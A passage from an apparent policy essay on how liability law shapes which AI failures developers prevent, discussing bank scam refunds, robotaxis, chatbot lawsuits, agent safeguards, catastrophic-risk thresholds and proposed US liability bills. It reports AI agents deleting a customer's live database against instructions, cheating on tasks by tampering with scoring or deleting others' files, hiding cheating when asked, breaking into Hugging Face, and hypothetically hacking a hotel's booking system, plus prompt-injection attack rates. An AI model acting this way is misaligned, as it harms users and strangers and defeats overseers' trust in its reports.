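The British results support the prediction that a company does more to prevent strangers' financial losses when it has to pay for them. They also complicate a result from Tsoy's model, in which moving liability from one company to another changes nothing because the companies adjust their prices. Total refunds stayed about the same after October 2024, but receiving firms began paying for part of them and tightened their controls. A victim's bank cannot easily charge thousands of other banks more when their account checks are careless. The developer of an AI agent and a stranger's bank have no price between them to adjust.

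Abolishing the economic loss rule would probably have a much weaker effect than the refund rule did. A British scam victim files a claim and usually gets the money within a week, without proving that any bank was careless. The receiving firm pays half of each refund, and 88 per cent of eligible losses are refunded, so it bears about 44 per cent of those losses. A stranger who sued an AI developer for negligence would need a lawyer, expert evidence and proof of fault. If one such victim in twenty recovered in full, the developer would bear 5 per cent of the losses, which is about what it may bear now in the better cases.

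Unlike developers, banks also have a regulator that can inspect them, decades of fraud data and a clear record of every payment. A developer may not learn that its agent sent a stranger's money to the wrong place unless somebody complains. Liability also works best when it falls on whoever can prevent the loss. About 69 per cent of British scams by number, and 30 per cent by value, begin on online platforms, which do not have to contribute to the refunds. Banks can stop the payments but not the fake advertisements that lead to them. Similarly, Railway was better placed than Anthropic to prevent a repeat of the PocketOS incident.

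None of these studies covers a company that had to choose between preventing injuries and preventing financial losses after the law changed for only one of them. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will create roughly that situation for products released after 9 December 2026, since it excludes purely financial loss. Researchers could compare how often new agents make each kind of mistake before and after that date. They would have to compare one kind of mistake with the other, because American customers could not serve as a control group if developers sell them the same agents as Europeans. They would also need developers to release test results for both kinds.

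## Which failures do AI developers visibly work to prevent?

The new European directive may eventually allow a cleaner test, but there is no data yet on the products it covers. For now, the best evidence of developers' priorities is what they publish and what they build into their products. If liability drives those priorities, we would expect developers to work harder to prevent injuries than financial losses, and to protect paying customers from financial losses more than they protect strangers.

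### Judging priorities without budgets

Without figures for safety spending, any comparison has to rely on indirect evidence. Published safety tests are easy to count, but a company may run tests that it never publishes. Safeguards in a product are visible, but a confirmation screen may be there partly so that the company can blame the user. Researchers can compare the dates of safety changes and lawsuits, but a lawsuit over a death also brings press coverage and questions from politicians, which could have prompted the change. Written policies show which harms a company is prepared to call severe, but writing them takes little effort.

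Counts of failures can mislead too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 unverified incidents that users of AI agents described in public posts. An AI classifier labelled 17.2 per cent of them as destructive actions and 3.4 per cent as severe. The posts come from websites popular with programmers, who notice when an agent deletes a file and know where to report it. A third party who loses money may not know that an agent was involved, so the list probably misses many of the losses that the law is least likely to compensate.

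### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes unusually detailed data on physical harm. In 2025 its researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving suspected serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer involving injured pedestrians. Waymo also lets outsiders download its crash data.

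An earlier study with the insurer Swiss Re used liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury and 88 per cent fewer for property damage. Claims data mostly cover losses that people can claim for, so they would not include the delay if a stalled car made a hundred people late for work.

Waymo's cars caused delays of this kind in December 2025, when a power cut turned off traffic lights in much of San Francisco. The cars could treat a junction without working lights as a four-way stop, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation. The requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars blocked the road. The drivers behind them were unlikely to be compensated for lost time or earnings, like Dobbs's shopkeeper beyond the fallen bridge. Waymo suspended its service and within days announced a software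 update to help the cars handle power cuts.

Waymo therefore acted quickly on a failure that mainly delayed strangers, although blocked roads can also hold up ambulances. It regularly publishes crash data but does not appear to do the same for these delays. Either a gap in liability or regulation could explain the difference. Since 2021, federal regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, so Waymo has to collect much of the crash data regardless of liability.

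Regulators can also impose much larger costs than an injured person can. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car knocked her into its path. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after investing more than $10 billion in it. If the accident caused the loss of even a twentieth of that investment, it cost General Motors about $500 million, roughly fifty times the settlement.

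Companies under the same rules still make different choices about disclosure. In 2025 Tesla had federal regulators withhold its written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information. Waymo publishes more, perhaps because its results are good or because it needs passengers and city governments to trust it, and neither reason depends much on tort law.

### Chatbots and self-harm

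Character.AI and OpenAI both made prominent safety changes soon after families sued them over the deaths of teenagers. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, about eight months after her son died. Within a day of the lawsuit, the company described new protections for minors, including suicide-prevention messages and a notice after an hour of use. Two Texas families sued the company that December, and it announced a separate model for users under 18 the same week.

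The parents of sixteen-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that day that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It introduced parental controls about a month later, and in January 2026 it began using a system that estimates whether a user is a minor.

This timing fits the theory that liability affects which failures developers prevent, since courts readily compensate wrongful death. But the public learned of each death when the family sued, so the effects of liability and publicity are almost impossible to separate. The companies may also have been preparing some of these changes before the lawsuits.

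Regulatory pressure could explain Character.AI's biggest change at least as well as liability could. On 29 October 2025 the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors. A judge had let Garcia's claims proceed five months earlier. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September, California had enacted a law on them on 13 October, and US senators had introduced a bill to keep minors off them on 28 October. Character.AI itself mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

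OpenAI also made some changes before the Raine lawsuit. In April 2025 it withdrew an update within days after users complained that it made ChatGPT too flattering. In early August it began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions. Garcia's case was well known by then, so OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a similar one. Galasso and Luo found that medical device companies similarly responded to lawsuits against their competitors.

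Comparing different harms from the same chatbot is more informative. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It reported that a new version gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory answers across several sensitive subjects. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable estimate of how often ChatGPT's tax or investment advice costs people money.

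Liability predicts this difference, but the severity of the harm explains it just as well. A company unaware of the economic loss rule would still give preventing suicides priority over preventing bad tax returns. Bad financial advice is also harder to measure, because an investment can lose money even when the advice was sensible.

### Agents with access to money and files

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025 with safeguards against financial mistakes. It had first tested an early version without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. The agent made 13 errors, five of which were irreversible or possibly serious, such as emailing the wrong person or ordering the wrong food. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards, which included asking the user to confirm important steps, reduced the risk by about 90 per cent.

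ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, asks for permission before it buys anything, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. Refusing prevents mistaken transfers by withholding the service, much as the polymer suppliers responded to lawsuits by restricting sales to implant makers. OpenAI took these steps even though its consumer terms tightly capped its liability. Customer demand is a more likely reason than liability, because few people would give a payment card to an agent that often buys the wrong thing.

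Developers also try to stop criminals from controlling agents through instructions hidden in web pages or emails, an attack called prompt injection. When Anthropic began testing an agent for the Chrome browser in August 2025, such attacks succeeded 23.6 per cent of the time without its new defences and 11.2 per cent with them. Anthropic also blocked the agent from financial websites. The security company Gray Swan reports in its *Latest News* that it ran a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and every model had some weakness.

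Limits on destructive commands have sometimes followed bad publicity. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database even though he had told it not to change anything. Within days of his describing the incident on social media, Replit's chief executive promised to separate test databases from live ones automatically. Replit apparently didn't need a lawsuit or an injury to make the change. But the customer was a well-known investor with a large audience, and a less prominent customer might have waited longer.

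These examples come from companies that chose to describe their safeguards. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kinds of information about 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025. They relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents' behavior, so an agent may have protections that its developer never documented.

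| Documented by the developer | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Browser agent asks before high-risk steps such as payments and logins | 4 |
| Coding agent asks before editing files or running commands | 3 |
| Defences against prompt injection in a consumer product | 7 |
| Isolation from the rest of the user's computer | 9 |
| No guardrails found | 9 |
| Safety report on the agent itself | 4 |
| Testing by an outside organisation | 3 |
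| No internal safety results found | 25 |

The four agents with their own safety reports were ChatGPT agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the others, customers mostly have to rely on what developers publish about the underlying model. Leon Staufer argues in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that this information is inadequate because important behaviour depends on an agent's planning, tools and memory. Tests of the model alone might not have revealed the memory failure that led Lobstar Wilde to give away its tokens.

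The most autonomous agents are not much better documented. The AI Agent Index website lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and only four of them have any published safety evaluation of the agent. Staufer and colleagues contrast ChatGPT agent, which asks for approval at checkout, with Perplexity's Comet browser, which carries on without asking once the user has given it a task. OpenAI and Perplexity are both American companies whose agents can shop for users, so a difference in liability law does not explain the difference in design.

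These gaps do not show that developers favour physical safety, because a developer that publishes no safety results provides no evidence about either physical or purely financial harm. Business customers also tend to ask for different evidence. Companies that sell agents to businesses often publish security certifications, which help customers satisfy their auditors but provide little information about how often the agent sends money to the wrong supplier. Many of these companies also leave customers to choose and configure the guardrails.

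The index better supports the narrower prediction about strangers. A purchase confirmation protects the person who pays for the agent but does little for the owners of websites the agent visits. Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement on how 16 of the 30 agents treat websites. Six agents presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers, and the developer of another advertised its ability to get past systems that block bots. Customers may well want these features, because an agent that websites turn away cannot finish its task. Customer demand therefore encourages developers to protect users but can also encourage them to burden outsiders.

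### What counts as a severe harm

Leading developers also have written policies on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people or "hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage". The economic damage does not have to involve damage to property, so the definition does not reflect the economic loss rule. However, the threshold is so high that the CrowdStrike outage, which cost about $10 billion, would fall far below it.

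The framework's other criteria make it even less likely to cover ordinary financial mistakes. OpenAI gives a risk the closest attention only if it is plausible, measurable and severe, was not possible with the tools of 2021, and would cause immediate or irremediable harm. People misdirected payments long before AI agents existed, and a recipient can often return the money. In the 2025 version, three kinds of capability met the criteria: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The policy therefore covers cyberattack capabilities, which could cause enormous financial losses, but it is not designed to prevent errors such as a bookkeeping agent paying invoices twice.

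California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the text in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these are risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as a model helping with a biological weapon, carrying out an autonomous cyberattack or escaping its developer's control.

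This covers more than physical damage, because the law defines property as tangible or intangible, but it does not cover all economic damage. Money an AI system stole from bank accounts would probably count, but profits businesses missed during an outage probably would not. PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count either.

The legislature considered wording that covered financial losses more clearly. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier draft described a threshold of harm to 100 people or $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". A later Assembly analysis lowers the number to 50 people and uses the final wording on property. The bill became stricter about injuries but lost its reference to money, although "intangible property" may include much of what that reference covered.

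SB 53 also changed how OpenAI describes severe harm. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations in California and Europe, and the framework uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of "property damages or losses". That wording is closer to property damage than the wording of OpenAI's voluntary policy, which counts all economic damage. OpenAI explains that the voluntary policy may define catastrophic risk differently. Legal definitions can evidently influence what developers write down, but OpenAI's own view of severe harm did not come from tort law.

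Anthropic's draft federal bill is harder to classify because press accounts do not specify whether "damage" means property damage. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that the government could seek to block a model only if it was about to put more than 50 people at risk of death or serious injury, or threatened damage above $1 billion. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays that the bill's language mirrors California's laws, which suggests that "damage" might mean property damage.

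| Document | Harm to people | Financial threshold | Kind of loss | Would a $10 billion outage from a careless update qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Any economic damage | No, too small |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | "Property damages or losses" | Unclear |
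| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | Damage to or loss of property | Probably not |
| Anthropic's draft bill | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | Damage, not further specified in press accounts | Not unless it involved one of the three listed dangers |

The thresholds also imply different weights for people and money. SB 53 pairs 50 casualties with $1 billion, or $20 million per casualty. If OpenAI's "thousands" means 2,000 people and its "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, its voluntary policy implies $100 million per casualty. The drafters were probably choosing round numbers rather than trying to value lives. Still, US transport regulators have recently valued preventing one death at about $13 million, so both documents set a fairly high threshold for financial harm relative to physical harm.

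SB 53 creates little financial liability for either kind of harm. LawAI, a research institute, points out that the law limits penalties to $1 million even for major incidents. That is 0.1 per cent of a $1 billion loss. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, described it as focused on transparency, in contrast to an earlier bill focused on liability.

Liability does not easily explain the attention to catastrophes. Shavell's analysis of limited assets predicts that a company will do too little to prevent harms so large that it could not pay for them. Yet OpenAI's most elaborate policy addresses these harms. Staufer and colleagues likewise found that safety reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google concentrate on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse.

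The founders' concerns are a more convincing explanation. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up the company largely because they were worried about the dangers of advanced AI, long before California passed SB 53. Such concerns have limits when they conflict with business. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's draft AI safety bill reads as though commercial interests had won, and that it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. After similar criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

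Founders' concerns may produce some of the pattern we would expect from liability rules. A company that worries mainly about pandemics and uncontrollable AI will work more on preventing physical harm than on preventing misdirected rent payments, regardless of what courts would make it pay. If so, making developers liable for purely financial losses would give them another reason to prevent those losses, but their founders would still worry more about physical harm.

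### Cheating rates under the same law

Developers' own reports may be selective, so outside tests are a useful check. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks (reward hacking). The test covers 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scoring system or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

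OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1 per cent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. All four companies are American and operate under broadly the same tort law, so that law cannot explain why Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eighty times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Differences within a single company are even harder to attribute to liability. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent, compared with 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent. Each company presumably faced much the same legal exposure for all its models, so differences in training, model size or the time available for testing are more plausible causes.

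Liability could still affect the general level of cheating, even if it does not explain the differences between developers. If American courts compensated strangers for purely financial losses, every developer might reduce its rate while the ranking stayed the same. The results show that a developer can achieve a low rate under current law, but they do not show that current law gives every developer enough reason to do so.

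Some of the pressure to prevent cheating likely comes from customers. An agent that fakes a test result instead of fixing a program is a bad product, and a business will notice if this happens often. Cheating is also fairly easy to measure, so engineers can tell whether a change in training has worked. Publicity may also have helped. Four months before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test, which gave the company an obvious reason to work on the problem.

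No company does best at everything. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the most resistant to prompt injection but cheated more often than the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models. Developers may be choosing to work on different failures, or a training method that reduces one failure may do little to reduce another. Neither a general commitment to safety nor a general fear of lawsuits would produce such different rankings by itself.

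The exact rates deserve some caution. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so the order of the best models is uncertain, but the gap between the best and worst models is clear. Gray Swan pays for its own public tests but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

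How a deployer sets up its agents can matter as much as who built them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94 per cent cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

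A deployer that lets its agents read one another's work could therefore make a fairly honest model cheat often. Rejecting the bad work does not solve the problem, because 34 per cent of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's cheat. The deployer has good reason to fix cheating that spoils its own accounts, but less reason to fix cheating in which agents delete somebody else's files to finish their work on time.

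## How would proposed laws extend liability to financial harm by AI agents?

When an AI agent deletes another company's files to finish its work on time, its developer and deployer may both avoid paying for the loss. Members of Congress and legal scholars have proposed changes to the law, which differ over which harms count, who may sue, whether the victim must prove carelessness, whether the developer or the deployer pays, and whether to cap damages or require insurance. Some proposals would make developers pay for almost any financial loss, while others would not help third parties who lost only money.

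### A hotel that cannot take bookings

Suppose a travel agency asks its AI agent to find forty rooms for a conference, and the best hotel in town shows no vacancies. The agent finds a flaw in the hotel's reservation system, breaks in to look for rooms the hotel is holding back, and corrupts the system in the process. The hotel cannot take bookings for a week. It spends $30,000 investigating the break-in and restoring the system, and loses $70,000 in profit, $50,000 of which goes to other hotels in town. A freelance tour guide who meets most customers in the hotel lobby loses $2,000. The hotel is a company, and neither it nor the guide has a contract with the travel agency or the agent's developer.

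Under current American law, the economic loss rule would probably defeat a negligence claim for the hotel's lost profit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers lost revenue as well as repairs, but the hotel would have to prove intent, and no person intended the break-in. The guide has no realistic claim. Johnson (2026) concludes in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may offer no clear answer in such cases.

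### The White House position

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). One reasonable argument for relying on existing law is that courts can apply general duties to products no legislator foresaw, whereas a statute written for today's agents may fit next year's badly. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that judge-made law was flexible enough to apply old principles to new situations. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reports that he named state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices as possible grounds for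 claims.

But existing law limits creators' liability through the economic loss rule, so applying Bessent's principle to the hotel's lost profit would require changing the law. Stanciuc also quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and worries that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The two lawsuits against OpenAI are testing whether developers are liable for break-ins by their own agents, so Weil's warning may prove too strong for those cases, but it describes the hotel's position well.

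The administration has also put informal pressure on developers. At the White House on 29 September, AI executives signed a safety commitment that President Trump called "morally binding". Ten days later, Eastland reports, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm". Taken literally, that would include the hotel's $70,000. However, the statement gave victims no right to sue, and the Force threatened developers only with unspecified consequences.

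### The AI LEAD Act

Of the proposed laws, the AI LEAD Act would most explicitly extend liability to financial harm. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it on 29 September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee (U.S. Senate, *S. 2937*, 2025). If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

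The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, defines harm to include physical injury, damage to property other than the AI system, severe emotional distress, and "financial or reputational injury". A developer would be liable for a careless design, a careless failure to warn, a broken promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. Liability for a dangerous defect would be strict, and the victim would not need a contract with the developer.

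Counting lost money as harm would also change which precautions the law requires. In a design case, the victim normally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks of harm. A court would therefore consider the financial losses a safeguard prevents along with the injuries. This approach is close to the second of Geistfeld's two tests, and it would require some safeguards that a test counting only injuries would not.

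Two other provisions would help the hotel prove its case. The bill's definition of design includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so the developer could not easily argue that nobody had taught the agent to hack. A court could also infer a defect without evidence of a specific flaw if defects ordinarily cause that kind of incident and this one was not caused solely by something else. The hotel might then avoid paying experts to examine the model, which can cost more than a $100,000 claim.

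The hotel may not be able to sue, though. The enforcement section allows lawsuits by the US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals, but does not mention companies. This is probably a drafting mistake, because the bill elsewhere defines a claimant as any person, including a corporation, and refers to harm "to business or consumer". A state attorney general could sue for a court order or other relief, but the bill provides for damages only on behalf of individuals. Read literally, the bill would let the tour guide sue over a $2,000 loss but not the hotel over a $100,000 loss. The guide would still have to show that the defect was a proximate cause of the loss, a test that courts use to exclude remote consequences.

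The developer would usually pay, not the travel agency. A deployer is liable if it substantially modifies the system or intentionally misuses it, and the agency did neither by having the agent look for hotel rooms. If the agency had told the agent to break in, the agency would be liable, and the developer might be too if that misuse was reasonably foreseeable. The agency might also have to pay if the developer was insolvent or beyond the reach of American courts. It could then try to recover the money from the developer, but a claim against an insolvent company is worth little, so deployers would have a reason to buy agents from developers that can pay.

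The bill would ban contract terms that waive the rights of developers' customers or "unreasonably" limit liability, which could help those customers. The ban would also protect claims under state law. A business in PocketOS's position could therefore ask a court to strike out a cap that let it recover only 2.4 per cent of its loss, even if the bill gave companies no federal claim. The bill does not cap damages or require developers to carry insurance.

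The AI LEAD Act fits the hotel's case better than the break-in at Hugging Face. Its strict liability and its test for defective design both depend on a product's condition "at the time of sale or distribution". OpenAI had not sold or distributed the experimental agents that escaped its tests. A company that kept its most dangerous agents for internal use might therefore avoid the most important parts of the law.

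### Liability for hacking by agents

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, take a narrower approach in their AI Agent Accountability Act. They announced it on 1 October 2026, according to a press release distributed by Targeted News Service. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced the bill, but the next day LaCasse still described the introduction as planned in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

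The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that victims and prosecutors would not always have to prove that a person intended the hack. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese press report, an operator would face civil and criminal liability if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage, and a developer would face both if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

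If the amended act keeps its current definition of loss, the hotel could claim the repairs and the revenue it lost during the interruption, about $100,000 in total. It could easily show that the developer of a leading model should have known the model could hack. The dispute would mostly be about whether the safeguards were reasonable, much like an ordinary negligence case without the economic loss rule. The travel agency would probably owe nothing, because it did not know what the agent would do. The guide would not have much of a claim, because the agent never accessed the guide's computer.

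Unless Hawley and Murphy also change the existing act's bar on civil claims for negligent software design, developers will cite it as a defence.

This approach would not help victims of ordinary mistakes. An agent that sends $3,000 of rent to the wrong account has not hacked anyone. The same is true of the office block's agent, which had permission to give the command that closed the trading firm's connection. Musser's criticism of laws limited to security vulnerabilities applies here too. A developer with few testers might move them from testing for mistaken payments to testing for hacking, although a model trained to respect access controls might also make fewer mistakes of other kinds.

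Hawley described the problem more broadly, saying at the hearing that an agent's makers should be responsible if it crashed a hospital emergency room or "shut down a bank so that folks can't get their money". LaCasse reports that Ohm suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers for damages and losses from cyberattacks by agents, but recommended strict liability only for serious physical injury or death. Under these proposals, seriously injured patients would have a stronger claim than the bank's customers, even if the same agent had caused both shutdowns in the same way.

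### The CLAIM Act and Blackburn's draft

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The hotel would therefore not have to identify a missing safeguard.

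The hotel might still recover nothing, because strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness but does not determine which losses can be recovered. Traditional American strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, covers only physical harm. If the final CLAIM Act followed that model, it would help a visitor who fell on a dark staircase but not a hotel left without bookings. If it defined harm as the AI LEAD Act does, the hotel could claim its full loss.

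The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft circulated by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, raises the same question. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that the act would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. The hotel could foreseeably lose profit if an agent disabled its reservation system, so a broad definition of harm would help the hotel. The travel agency would face a greater risk of liability than under the AI LEAD Act, because deployers would have their own duty. The draft would override some state AI laws but let states offer stronger protection, so a developer could still face rules that vary by state.

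### Three approaches from legal scholars

Ramakrishnan would keep negligence as the main basis for claims but extend the duty of care to economic and emotional injury when a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer. For example, if a model broke into a hotel's reservation system, its developer would owe the hotel a duty because a human who did the same would be committing a crime. Ramakrishnan would also add a malfunction doctrine from product liability. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of what people could legitimately expect from it, a jury could hear the case without further evidence of carelessness.

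The hotel would then have a good chance of recovering its $100,000 from the developer, although the jury could still decide that the developer had been careful enough. Negligence would also cover harm by agents that escape from internal tests. Ramakrishnan lists internal deployment among the gaps in product liability.

The extended duty depends on both how the agent behaved and what the victim lost. If the agent in the office block mistakes a working server for scrap, as a careless technician might, the design studio may still have no claim for its database. The studio's claim is much stronger if the agent deletes the database to make room for its own files after being warned not to touch it. Developers would therefore have more reason to prevent theft, deception and break-ins, but little new reason to prevent honest mistakes that cost strangers money.

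Weil goes further in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026), proposing changes that would make AI companies responsible for both the conduct of their systems and the risk of catastrophe. Weil's forthcoming law review article, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, focuses on strict liability and punitive damages. If strict liability covered financial loss, the hotel would not have to prove carelessness. Punitive damages would make the developer pay for a larger disaster that the same failure could have caused.

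Suppose that for every 10,000 break-ins like the one at the hotel, one would cause $10 billion in losses, of which the developer and its insurers could pay only $1 billion. Spread over the smaller cases, the other $9 billion comes to about $900,000 each. A court would add that amount as punitive damages to the hotel's $100,000, so the developer would pay for the risk of catastrophe before it happened. The weakness of this approach is that experts could easily disagree about the odds by a factor of a hundred. If one put them at one in 100,000 and another at one in 1,000, punitive damages would be either $90,000 or $9 million, depending on whom the jury believed.

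Logue would separate physical from financial harm more sharply. People injured by AI systems would receive fixed benefits through a federal scheme modelled on workers' compensation, without proving fault, and could no longer bring state tort claims for the same injuries. Logue favours this partly because health and disability insurers do not charge people more for using risky AI products, so users have too little financial reason to avoid those products or demand safer ones. For AI that gives financial or legal advice, Logue would rely on a heightened duty of care, a duty of loyalty to the client, and strict liability for failures to carry out instructions.

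These duties would help the household whose agent pays the wrong person, but not the hotel, which is nobody's client and suffered no physical harm. In the worked example, a developer that bears a quarter of both its physical and its financial losses divides a fixed total of 10 units equally between physical and financial safety. If Logue's plan raised only its share of the physical losses, to the full amount, the developer would spend 7 units on physical safety and 3 on financial safety. With separate budgets, it would spend more on physical safety and the same as before on financial safety. Logue's plan might compensate injured people well, but it would give developers no new reason to prevent the hotel's loss.

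| Proposal | Does purely financial harm count? | Basis of liability | Who usually pays | Hotel's likely recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Yes | Negligence, or strict for dangerous defects | Developer | $100,000 if companies may sue, otherwise probably nothing |
| Hawley and Murphy's bill | Yes, from hacking | Missing safeguards and knowledge that the agent could hack | Developer | About $100,000 |
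| CLAIM Act | Depends on the final definition | Strict | Developer | $0 to $100,000 |
| Blackburn's draft | Depends on the final definition | Duty to prevent foreseeable harm | Developer or deployer | $0 to $100,000 |
| Ramakrishnan | Yes, if the agent acts like a serious wrongdoer | Negligence, with easier proof | Developer | $100,000 if a jury finds carelessness |
| Weil | Depends on the scope of strict liability | Strict, with punitive damages | Developer | $100,000 or much more |
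| Logue | Yes, mainly for clients | Strict for failures to follow instructions | Developer or adviser | Probably nothing |

### A shield for developers

In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a bill that would instead limit developers' liability. Her RISE Act would protect developers from civil claims when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and financial advisers use AI tools to serve clients, if the developers publish certain information about how their models work. The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill would not change liability for self-driving cars.

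Lummis argues that professionals can judge a tool's output and should remain responsible for their own advice. This makes sense when an adviser reads an AI system's recommendation before passing it to a client, but less sense when an agent places 500 trades before the adviser can review them. The shield would also cover some physical harm, such as a patient's injury from a doctor's mistake, so it would not simply widen the gap between liability for physical and financial harm.

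The bill would probably not affect the hotel's claim, because a travel agency is not a learned profession and the hotel is not its client. But if an accountant's AI agent broke into the hotel's system while preparing a client's tax return, the developer would no doubt argue that the bill's shield applied, and Congress would need to make clear that it did not.

### Users, costs and competition with China

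Many objections to these proposals concern who should be liable. Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it was unsettled whether users share legal responsibility for what they tell models to do. A user who orders a break-in obviously should, but the travel agency only asked for rooms and could hardly have trained the agent not to hack. Making developers pay for all the harm would give users less reason to set sensible limits, much as aircraft owners seem to have taken less care while they could sue the manufacturer. The AI LEAD Act's division between ordinary use and intentional misuse is a fair compromise, but it does not clearly cover a careless user who gives an agent every password in the company.

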